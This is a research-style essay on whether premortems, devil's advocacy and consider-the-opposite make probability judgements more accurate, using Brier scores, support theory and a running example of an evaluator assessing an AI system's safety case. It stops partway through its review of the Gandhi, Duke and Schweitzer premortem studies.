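# Do premortems and devil's advocacy improve probability judgements when evidence is sparse?

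## What are these methods, and what would count as an improvement?

In a premortem, people assume that a plan or forecast has failed and write down why. In devil's advocacy, an appointed person or team argues against the favoured conclusion, whatever they believe. Project managers use premortems before a launch, and American intelligence agencies have tried appointing devil's advocates to challenge their own analysts. Both methods are reputed to reduce overconfidence. People who have just explained an imagined failure may well state a lower probability of success, but that probability may be more or less accurate than their original one. A method counts as an improvement here only if it makes stated probabilities more accurate, especially when evidence is sparse.

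An evaluator has to estimate the probability that an AI system will get through its first year in a particular use without causing serious harm. She has twelve test results, all passes, and the developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and someone else decides whether the argument holds. She puts the probability of avoiding serious harm at 90%. A colleague then asks her to suppose that the year is over and the system did cause serious harm, and to explain how it happened. Ten minutes later, she has listed seven possible causes and lowered her estimate to 75%. The question is whether 75% is a better estimate than 90%, even though she has no new test results.

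### The procedures

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a five-step exercise. The team hears a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends the next few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention because they seem impolitic. Then each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep taking turns until the group has recorded every reason. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

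In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains what went wrong. This rules out the answer "not much", which a team that likes its plan can give when asked in an ordinary critique what might go wrong. Klein based the method on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future outcome as if it had already happened.

The private writing serves a different, social purpose. Klein wanted to make it safe for people who knew the project and worried about it to speak up. In one of his examples, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In this case, the premortem worked by drawing out knowledge that people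 in the room already had. An evaluator who does the exercise alone still imagines the failure but doesn't get that benefit.

Klein's procedure does not include estimating a probability. It ends with a better plan, and a team that has improved its plan may be right to finish more confident than it began. An evaluator, however, usually cannot fix the system she is assessing. She can ask for more tests or refuse approval, but if she has to give an answer today, she can revise only her probability estimate.

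In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to argue against a proposal. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, Marchio's history of the practice in the US intelligence community, traces the office to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. According to a note in the CIA's printing of that history, the holder's job was to document all possible arguments against a candidate for beatification or canonization. *Dialectical Approach*, an undated handbook page from the University of Udine, describes a business version in which an administrator proposes a plan and an appointed critic searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. The critic either writes a report or confronts the administrator in front of the key decision makers. The decision makers then accept the plan, modify it or have it redeveloped.

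Intelligence analysts seem to ask for more than fault-finding. In *Devil's Advocacy*, an unofficial online summary of their techniques, the advocate sets out the prevailing judgement with its key assumptions and evidence, then builds the best possible case for an alternative explanation. This version may affect a probability differently from fault-finding alone. The evaluator can learn from a list of flaws that the argument for safety is weaker than it looked. A worked-out alternative also gives her another explanation to weigh it against.

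Dialectical inquiry develops the rival case further by having a whole group construct it. Mason introduced it in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), arguing that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions and suggest new, more relevant ones. One group develops a plan and lists its key assumptions. A second group takes each assumption, invents a plausible counter-assumption, and uses it to look for new data, reinterpret the old data and devise a counter-plan. Both groups then argue their plans before a review group that includes the senior manager, with a facilitator to keep the debate civil. Finally, everyone pools the assumptions that mattered in the debate, discards the unacceptable ones and draws up a new plan from the rest. According to the handbook page, if two assumptions still compete, the group either rewords them until both sides can accept them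 or designs a simple test to decide between them. Such a test would bring in new evidence, which the premortem does not require.

Such a procedure requires many people, and it may be hard to find ones who will carry it out honestly. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that companies could find anyone willing to attack a planning idea by completely contradicting it. Even so, Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy in the fifty years after Mason.

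Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to an individual to list reasons why their own answer might be wrong. It needs no group, and it changes only which reasons that person looks for. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tried two forms of it on general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the longer form, people filled in a two-by-two table with reasons for and against each answer and rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. They then chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. In the shorter form, they chose first, wrote down the single best reason against their choice, and then stated the probability. Both forms differ from a premortem in that they end with a probability and leave open whether the answer is wrong.

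### Scoring a probability

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated person makes many claims at 80%, about 80% of them come true. Overconfidence is a cruder measure: the mean stated probability of being right minus the proportion of answers that are right. In a study by Koriat and colleagues, quiz-takers given ordinary instructions stated a mean probability of 72.0% and got 62.9% of their answers right, an overconfidence of 9.1 percentage points.

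A person can show no overconfidence on that measure and still be badly calibrated. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60% to half of their answers and is right on 80% of them, then assigns 90% to the other half and is right on 70%. Their mean stated probability and their overall proportion right are both 75%, because their underconfidence on the first half cancels out their overconfidence on the second.

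The Brier score catches errors of this sort. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% about everything scores 0.25. The score has a property that makes it popular with people who run forecasting contests. If an event has a true probability $p$ and a forecaster states $f$, the expected score is

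$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first part does not depend on the forecast. The second part is smallest when $f$ equals $p$, so forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

We can use that expression to work out whether the evaluator's change from 90% to 75% improves her expected score. Suppose that systems like hers, with evidence like hers, get through the year safely 75% of the time. Stating 90% has an expected score of 0.2100 and stating 75% has one of 0.1875, so the cut improves her expected score by 0.0225. Now suppose that such systems get through safely 90% of the time. Stating 90% has an expected score of 0.0900 and stating 75% has one of 0.1125, so the same cut, made for the same reasons, worsens her expected score by 0.0225. The break-even point is 82.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, so the cut helps only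 if the true rate is lower than that.

An exercise that only lowers confidence helps people who were overconfident and harms people who were not. Quiz-takers would often benefit, because in the earlier research that Koriat and colleagues summarise, answers to which people gave a probability of 90% were typically right only about 75% of the time. People who state probabilities for a living may not all be this overconfident. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, trained people to forecast world events, and the training materials covered excess caution as well as overconfidence, because either one worsens a Brier score.

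The Brier score also has a three-part decomposition, which Koriat and colleagues took from Murphy (1973). Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts at probability $f_k$, of which a proportion $\bar{o}_k$ come true, and $\bar{o}$ is the proportion that come true over all the groups together. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

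The calibration term is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't. It is subtracted, so higher is better. The base-rate term depends only on how common the event is. Forecasters can't change it when they are predicting events in the world. In a quiz, however, the "event" is that the chosen answer is right, so people who know more get a lower term, which is why Koriat and colleagues call it "knowledge".

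For their quiz-takers under ordinary instructions, the three terms were 0.022, 0.009 and 0.233, which gives a Brier score of 0.246. That is barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time, even though they got 62.9% of the questions right. If they had stated 62.9% confidence in every answer, they would have scored 0.233. Their varying confidence carried some information, but they lost more through miscalibration (0.022) than they gained through resolution (0.009).

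Resolution matters because an evaluator can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 systems will prove safe. An evaluator who gives each one an 80% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is zero and her Brier score is 0.16. A second evaluator gives 80 of the systems a 90% chance, and 72 of them prove safe. He gives the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 of them prove safe. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his resolution is 0.04 and his Brier score is 0.12.

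Suppose a premortem then leads him to lower every forecast by fifteen percentage points. The systems stay in the same two groups, so his resolution does not change. His calibration term rises from 0 to 0.0225, which worsens his score to 0.1425. If his forecasts had started fifteen points too high, the cut would have fixed his calibration, but he still would have learned nothing new about which systems to worry about. To improve resolution, the exercise has to turn up reasons that apply to some systems more than to others, and he has to give those reasons the right weight.

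None of this helps much with a single case. If the evaluator's system gets through the year safely, her original 90% would have scored 0.01 and her revised 75% scores 0.0625, so the revision looks like a mistake. But if the true rate was 75%, the revision was correct and would still look like a mistake three times out of four. Koriat and colleagues found these measures extremely unstable when calculated from the ten answers each person gave in each condition, so they pooled the answers of all 68 people, which gave them 680 per condition. Few safety case reviewers will ever have that many outcomes to check their judgements against.

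### Sparse evidence

Evidence is sparse when there are few or no relevant observations, so the estimate rests largely on judgement. This can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies. The evaluator's twelve passes may come from tests under the conditions in which people will use the system. If so, she has relevant results but too few of them. Twelve passes are consistent with a wide range of failure rates, and more tests of the same kind would narrow that range.

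Or she may have twelve thousand passes, all from a simulator in which the users are polite, the inputs are short and nobody tries to misuse anything. A statistician could use those results to calculate a very narrow range for the failure rate in the simulator. Twelve thousand more passes would narrow that range further, but she would learn hardly anything more about the first year of real use, because she would still have no reason to believe, or to doubt, that the results transfer.

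A premortem cannot supply test results, so it does not directly help an evaluator whose only problem is having too few. It is more likely to help when the relevance of the results is in doubt, because "the real users behaved differently from the simulated ones" is the sort of cause people write down when told that a system has failed. But people also need to know enough about the subject to tell plausible causes from implausible ones, and they may lack that knowledge when evidence is sparse.

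### What the studies measure

Research on these methods has measured four different outcomes, and writers sometimes cite a study of one as though it had measured another.

The number of reasons is the easiest measure to record, but it doesn't show how many of them are correct. The only research Klein cites is a 1989 experiment on prospective hindsight by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he presents as evidence of a greater ability to identify reasons correctly. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment counted reasons and did not assess their quality. By that measure, the evaluator's seven causes would score the same even if only two of them were real dangers.

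Confidence is how sure people say they are, before and after the exercise. An experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010), which Collins also describes, measured it among students assessing a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Like the evaluator's move from 90% to 75%, a fall in confidence could be a correction or a new error, and we can only tell which by comparing the numbers with outcomes.

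Measuring calibration requires making that comparison over many judgements. Studies that report calibration often also report resolution or a Brier score, and these measures are the most direct evidence of whether stated probabilities have become more accurate. They are also the hardest to obtain for the kind of question the evaluator faces, because her system's first year has no answer key, unlike a quiz.

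Decision quality is a separate measure, because a decision depends on a threshold as well as a probability. If the evaluator approves systems at 80% or above, her revision turns an approval into a refusal. If the threshold is 99%, she would have refused at 90% anyway, and even a large gain in accuracy might change nothing. Researchers also have to define a good decision. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared the quality of groups' recommendations and assumptions with the average quality of what their members produced individually. Chanin and Simko objected to a related earlier study because it relied on judges to evaluate the plans. They instead had students and managers play a business simulation, and treated larger plant and research budgets as a sign of better long-term positioning. This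 measure doesn't need judges, but it assumes that spending more was the right decision.

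## Why could imagining failure change a probability when no new data arrive?

The evaluator lowered her estimate from 90% to 75% after only imagining a harmful year, which gave her no new observations. If supposing an event were evidence for it, she could reach any probability she liked by choosing what to suppose. An ideal reasoner who had already thought of every way the system could fail, and weighted each correctly, would gain nothing from a premortem. Starting at 90%, such a reasoner would suppose the failure, explain it, then drop the supposition and return to 90%.

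Real evaluators are less thorough, so they can have good reasons to change the number. The evaluator may have recalled mostly evidence that favoured safety. Perhaps she once read that a similar system went wrong after a routine software update, but didn't remember it while reading about why the new system is safe. The report is old evidence, but she left it out of her 90%. Or she may have missed a possibility altogether. If she had thought of harm only as wrong answers, and the premortem made her notice that someone could steal the users' records, then her probabilities had added up to 100% over an incomplete list. She now has to give theft some probability, and some of that has to come from "no harm".

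Either way, the size of the correction should depend on what she found. A half-remembered report about a very different system should carry little weight. The instruction to imagine failure should carry none by itself, although psychological research suggests that people give it some.

### Reasons that come to mind

There is fairly direct evidence that people base their confidence mainly on the reasons for their answer. When Koriat and colleagues had quiz-takers rate their reasons, confidence in an answer correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for it and at 0.00 with that of the reasons against it. Someone who arrives at 90% this way has mostly counted the reasons in favour, so looking for contrary reasons could bring her estimate closer to what she already knows. She may still weigh those reasons badly. The quiz-takers had written down reasons against their answers, and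 the strong ones lowered their confidence no more than the weak ones did.

### Unpacking a possibility into cases

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some support, $s(A)$, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is true, the judged probability of $A$ is

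$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Suppose an evaluator assigns a support of 9 to "a safe year" and 1 to "a harmful year". She puts the probability of a safe year at 90%.

To unpack a description is to replace it with a list of the cases it covers. "Death due to an accident" becomes "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident". The two phrases cover exactly the same deaths, but the longer one usually seems likelier. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ divide $H$ between them without overlapping, then

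$$s(H) \le s(H_1 \lor H_2) \le s(H_1) + s(H_2)$$

The middle term is the support for a description that names both cases, and the right-hand side is the sum of the support people give each case when they judge the cases separately.

If replacing the single word "harmful" with the evaluator's seven causes raises its support from 1 to 3, her probability of a safe year falls to 9/12, or 75%. A premortem unpacks only the harmful side, but she could also unpack the safe year into events such as users checking the answers, or staff noticing trouble early and switching the system off. If that tripled its support too, from 9 to 27, her probability would return to 27/30, or 90%.

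Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

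Perhaps some doctors hadn't thought of appendicitis until they saw it listed. If so, the longer list corrected an omission, as a premortem might for the evaluator. But Redelmeier and colleagues give no true frequencies for patients like this one, so we can't tell whether 69% was more accurate than 50%.

In another experiment, they did have frequencies to compare with the doctors' estimates. They told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for between one and ten years, or living longer than that. The average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation here, because nobody needs reminding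 that a patient might live for between one and ten years. Naming a period of survival seems to have been enough to make physicians overestimate its probability.

In support theory, totals above 100% arise because people discount the outcomes that a question groups together as "anything else". Suppose each of four outcomes has a support of 1 when named but only 0.5 when grouped with the others. Someone judging one named outcome will give it 1/(1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, so the four separate judgements will total 160%.

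Evidence that fits every option pushes the total further above 100%. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) asked 115 people how likely it was that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Although the student had to be majoring in one of the four, only 7 people gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less. Totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which seemed related to all four subjects, than when it was French literature or modern physics. An evaluator who judges her seven causes of harm one at a time and adds up the results will probably overshoot in the same way, especially if some detail of the case fits all seven.

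Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students how likely the heart patient was to survive his hospital stay and others how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, which suggests that the students were not simply overrating whichever outcome they were asked about. So asking the evaluator about harm instead of safety might make little difference until she starts listing causes. However, the total is not always so close to 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which the probabilities of all the possible outcomes total less than 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% with only two outcomes, and revised the support formula to allow for people treating the hypothesis in question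 differently from its rival.

Naming possibilities can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to another group of medical students, using two versions with the same symptoms. 20% recommended a head scan when the description mentioned sinusitis as one possible diagnosis among many, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions, including bleeding around the brain.

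Redelmeier and colleagues suggest unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence, which is a point in favour of premortems. They also advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. The evaluator could do both by describing how the year might go well in as much detail as how it might go badly, but the standard premortem doesn't include this step.

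### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Explaining a failure, as people do in a premortem, seems to raise its judged probability. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that doing so made them more confident that it was true. Koehler proposes that people temporarily treat the possibility as true and ask how well it could account for the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, and leads them to neglect other viable possibilities. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to increase their confidence in it, and a premortem does this by asking people to assume that the plan has failed.

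Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the finding to a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz. People read psychiatric case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they rated it as more likely than people who had not explained it. Other researchers have found the same effect with elections and sports. In one study, people who had explained a social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

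Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which participants explained how they might do well on a future anagram task and then thought it more likely that they would. If the evaluator's colleague had asked her to imagine a harmless year and explain how it came about, she might have moved from 90% to 95%. Two evaluators with the same evidence would then be twenty percentage points apart because their colleagues had asked them to imagine different outcomes.

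An outcome may seem more likely even when people haven't tried to explain how it could happen. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate the probability of an outcome when a question merely states it together with a condition, such as "How likely is oil to pass $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying crude?" But people who struggle to think of many ways to fail may end up reassured. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found that students lost confidence about an exam after listing three ways to fail, but not after struggling to list twelve.

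While the evaluator supposes that the system caused harm, she would probably look for an explanation of her twelve passes that fits, such as that the tests were too easy. That explanation may be right, but it addresses only whether a harmful system could have passed. The passes favour safety to the extent that safe systems pass such tests more often than harmful ones, and she cannot judge that while she considers only the harmful case.

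The explanation effect can also be a reason to do a premortem. Before her premortem, the evaluator had read the developer's long explanation of why the system is safe. If she took the developer's conclusion for granted as she read, her 90% may already have been too high, and explaining a failure would bring it back down. Hirt and Markman cite several experiments in which people who explained one outcome and then its opposite showed less of the bias.

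People might split the difference between their two explanations, or get confused and choose the middle of the scale, but either habit would improve an estimate only by luck. Hirt and Markman favoured another account, in which people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they had thought and then consider further possibilities. Their experiments supported this account, since explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when that outcome was not the opposite of the first, although the effect depended on how plausible people found it.

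That is encouraging for an evaluator who was too easily persuaded by the safety case. But nobody has measured how far the safety case lowered her estimate of harm, so nobody can say whether the premortem raised it by the right amount. If she had read the developer's argument sceptically, the premortem had little to correct and may have left her estimate too high.

### When an objection counts as evidence

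We can distinguish a correction from an inflated fear by treating the result of the search as evidence. The evaluator has no new facts about the system, but she has learned that she found a serious objection when she looked for one. How much this should change her probability depends on how often she would find one even if the system were sound.

Take a claim in a safety case, such as "the tests resemble real use". Before the search, she gives some probability to its being false. Bayes' rule then gives

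$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{found})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{found})} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{found}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{found}\mid\text{true})}$$

where "found" means that she found a serious objection. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the objection should not move her at all, however alarming it sounds.

The claim is already either true or false, so a prior of 10% describes her uncertainty rather than a physical chance. Courts face the same situation with past events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes an interpretation of probability on which people can hold different degrees of belief about such events given the available evidence.

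Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 claims are unsound. A discerning reviewer finds serious objections to 70% of the unsound claims and 20% of the sound ones, or 70 unsound claims and 180 sound ones. When she finds an objection, the probability that the claim is unsound is 70/250, or 28%. She finds no serious objections to the other 750 claims, of which 30 are unsound, so the probability for each of those is 4%. An indiscriminate reviewer finds serious objections to 60% of the unsound claims and 55% of the sound ones, so she learns very little whether or not she finds an objection.

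| | Discerning reviewer | Indiscriminate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an objection if the claim is unsound | 70% | 60% |
| Finds an objection if the claim is sound | 20% | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio of an objection | 3.5 | 1.09 |
| Probability unsound before the search | 10% | 10% |
| Probability unsound after finding an objection | 28% | 10.8% |
| Probability unsound after finding none | 4% | 9.0% |

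The indiscriminate reviewer objects to 555 of the 1,000 claims and the discerning reviewer objects to 250, so a study that counted reasons would rank the indiscriminate reviewer higher.

An empty search should also make a reviewer more confident in the claim. For the discerning reviewer, the average of 28% and 4%, weighted by how often each result comes up, is exactly the 10% she started with. This holds for anyone who updates correctly. So a reviewer who expects a premortem to lower her confidence whatever she finds should lower it before she starts, and she doesn't need the exercise to do that.

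Premortems are especially prone to this mistake because they start from the assumption that there is something to find. Almost anyone who is told that a system has caused harm can list a few causes, whether or not the system is safe, so the fact that the evaluator produced a list has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Her seven causes should count against the system only if she would have come up with fewer or weaker ones for a safe system.

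The Brier score can measure the harm from getting this wrong. If both reviewers say 10% about every claim and never search for objections, their expected score is 0.090. The discerning reviewer can improve hers to 0.079 by searching and updating correctly. The indiscriminate reviewer cannot noticeably improve on 0.090. If she reacts to her objections as though she were discerning, and says 28% after finding one and 4% after finding none, her score worsens to 0.107, so she would do better not to search.

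### The effect of having little evidence

Suppose the evaluator knew that 900 of the last 1,000 comparable systems had got through their first year without causing serious harm. The 10% failure rate would already reflect every cause of failure among those systems, including causes that nobody would think to list in a premortem. She would therefore have good reason to stay near 90%, however vivid an imagined failure was, unless it pointed to some way in which her system differed from the others.

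With twelve passes of doubtful relevance, she has no such record to constrain her estimate. She judges how likely harm is largely by what she can bring to mind, and ten minutes of writing can change that a great deal. But a shortage of data does not improve her likelihood ratio, which depends on whether she can tell a real flaw from an apparent one. Sparse evidence therefore makes premortems and devil's advocacy more influential without making them more accurate. It also makes the error harder to detect, because without a record of which past claims proved sound, she cannot tell which of the two reviewers she resembles.

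## What has the premortem been shown to do?

To find out whether premortems make people more like the discerning reviewer or the indiscriminate one, a researcher could give them plans whose outcomes she already knew and check how many of their objections pointed to things that went wrong. Only one of the experiments below comes close to this. In the others, researchers counted reasons, asked people how confident they felt, or watched how well teams performed.

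### More reasons

The best-known number about premortems, 30%, comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. In Collins's account, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein described this increase in the number of reasons as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

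Listing 30% more reasons can raise the number of correct ones by much more or much less than 30%. Suppose a team lists ten reasons a project might fail, four of which are real dangers, and prospective hindsight adds three more. If all three are real, the number of real dangers identified rises from four to seven, a gain of 75%. If none is, the team still has four, along with nine false leads instead of six. Klein's 30% gain in correctly identified reasons would follow if the extra reasons were right as often as the first ten. That may be roughly true, but someone would have to check.

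Other organisations have changed the claim further. In 2017, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) recommended premortems to its members, who are contractors at US Department of Energy facilities. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks, which turns an approximate figure into a maximum. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* turns the increase into a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes for people who imagine an event has already occurred, which is lower than they would get by guessing on yes-or-no questions.

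It is also unclear which part of the instruction produces the extra reasons. Someone who imagines that a plan has failed both treats the failure as certain and looks back on it. "This plan will certainly fail next year" would keep the certainty without the looking back. If the certainty produces the extra reasons, an evaluator doesn't need to imagine looking back from the future. But she should then be more careful with her revised estimate, because assuming that failure is certain is the part of the exercise most likely to alarm her without good reason.

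EFCOG also reported that teams at the Savannah River nuclear site held 39 premortems over almost eight years. Each took about three hours and produced between 11 and 60 risks, for a total of 1,232. Project teams entered 425 risks in their formal registers, and 313 of these (74%) came from premortems. The rest came from later reviews, in which the teams went through each project one activity at a time.

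EFCOG concluded that premortems elicit risks far more efficiently than other techniques. But the premortems came first, so they got credit for every obvious risk, and the later reviews could only add what was left. A fairer comparison would have started half the projects with the review. The later reviews found major and minor risks in about the same proportions as the premortems did, so the risks that the premortems missed were not all minor. The risk register also lists only what people thought might happen. To learn whether the premortems had found the right risks, EFCOG would have had to count how many of the 1,232 listed risks happened, and how many of the problems that the projects actually had were missing from the list.

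A single case can show what a useful reason looks like. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two premortems that their six-person team held while designing a device that people with little computer experience could borrow from a library and use at home to video-call a human tutor. In an hour and a half, the team listed 30 ways the system could fail and 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had considered before. They also realised that they had worked only with lenders who were already committed to the tutoring programme, and would need to design for librarians who were unfamiliar with it and perhaps not very keen.

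The premortem led the team to notice that they had been learning from unrepresentative people. The same kind of doubt could help an evaluator whose simulated users are all polite. However, there was no second team for comparison, and ninety minutes of ordinary discussion might have led to the same thought. Bettin and colleagues add that a premortem cannot guarantee completeness, and that in high-hazard work people should use it alongside more deliberate methods.

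Other researchers at Michigan Technological University did compare the premortem with a method in which people consider a worst-case scenario. When 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced. When 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, those using the premortem gave more reasons. The experiments differed in other ways too, so unfamiliarity may not explain the different results. If it does, premortems add the most reasons when people know least about the plan and are least able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

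### Less confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed the flu-lockdown plan under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem condition.

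The cons-only list is the more useful comparison because students in both conditions wrote down what was wrong with the plan. The main difference is that those doing a premortem first assumed the plan had failed. They may have been right to lose more confidence if that assumption helped them find more serious problems. But if they found much the same problems and simply believed in them more, the extra loss was the explanation effect again and had nothing to do with the plan. Veinott and colleagues attribute the fall in confidence to the assumption of certain failure and the focus on reasons for it, either of which could lower confidence in a sound plan as well as a poor one.

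The rise that followed is harder to interpret. A student might start at 70%, fall to 50% after the premortem and climb to 65% after thinking of solutions. Both later numbers could be right, 50% for the original plan and 65% for the improved one. But a student who was swayed by whatever he had just written about would give the same numbers without learning anything about lockdowns. It is also natural that confidence rose most where it had fallen furthest, since it had the most room to rise there.

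To tell these two students apart, someone would have to try out many plans in both versions and count how often each version succeeded, which nobody can do with flu lockdowns. The fall and rise in confidence therefore show that confidence responds to the exercise, but not whether accuracy improved or worsened each time.

Suppose the evaluator sends her seven causes to the developer, who proposes seven fixes, and her estimate rises from 75% to 88%. After imagining these fixes, she has regained most of the confidence she lost when she imagined a failure, but nobody has tested the system or the fixes in the meantime.

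*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, tested whether imagining success raises confidence in the same way. In the study, 53 students at Michigan Tech imagined that the university's IT department had emailed them about a possible security breach, giving them five days to change their password or lose access to the network. They reviewed a plan and rated their confidence that it would succeed from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that the plan had completely failed, others imagined that it had completely succeeded, and both groups explained why. The rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then rated the plan again.

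Confidence fell more after the premortem than in the other two groups (p = 0.024), and only the premortem group differed from the control group. Perhaps the students already took success for granted, so imagining it added nothing, while the premortem corrected a one-sided view. But with about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in confidence among those who imagined success. The result also doesn't show that the students were overconfident before the premortem. Most people can presumably change a password within five days, and if so, the students who lost confidence probably became less accurate.

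In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups. The sample is too small to show that the two are equivalent. Still, the result fits a little poorly with Klein's explanation that the method works because groups benefit from hearing what their quieter members know. If people lose about as much confidence alone as in groups, the size of that loss is a poor measure of how much they have learned.

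Keysor and colleagues report results only for students' confidence and how well the students felt they understood the plan. They leave reasons, solutions and forecasts to future studies, yet they conclude that the premortem led to better idea generation.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, used a much larger sample of 2,345 people across three preregistered studies and a pilot. In the three main studies, 937 people predicted NBA basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves health goals. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Everyone except the people with health goals could earn money for doing well.

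Gandhi and colleagues asked people who had made a prediction or set a goal to do a premortem, which meant imagining a bad outcome and listing at least two reasons for it. They compared this group with people who explained a good outcome (a "preparade"), people who explained an outcome that wasn't described as good or bad, and people who were given no outcome to explain. In the main studies, everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating their prediction, before reporting their confidence.

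People who did the premortem were less confident, especially compared with those who did the preparade. That comparison probably overstates the premortem's effect. If explaining a bad outcome lowers confidence by five points and explaining a good one raises it by five, the two groups end up ten points apart, and the premortem accounts for only half of the gap. The comparison with people who did neither exercise is a better guide to what the evaluator should expect.

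Gandhi and colleagues describe the lower confidence as a reduction in overconfidence, but it is one only if people had been expecting better results than they got. Depending on the study, people rated how well they would do from 0 to 10, placed themselves in a quartile relative to others, or estimated how many of 20 anagrams they would solve. A rating of 7 out of 10 has no right answer, so a drop to 6 can't be counted as a correction. The anagram estimates can be compared with the number each person solved. Quartile placements can also show overconfidence in a whole group. If everyone in a contest places themselves relative to the others, with 1 as the lowest quartile, the average should be 2.5, so an average of 3 means that people overrate themselves on average, though it can't show which people do.

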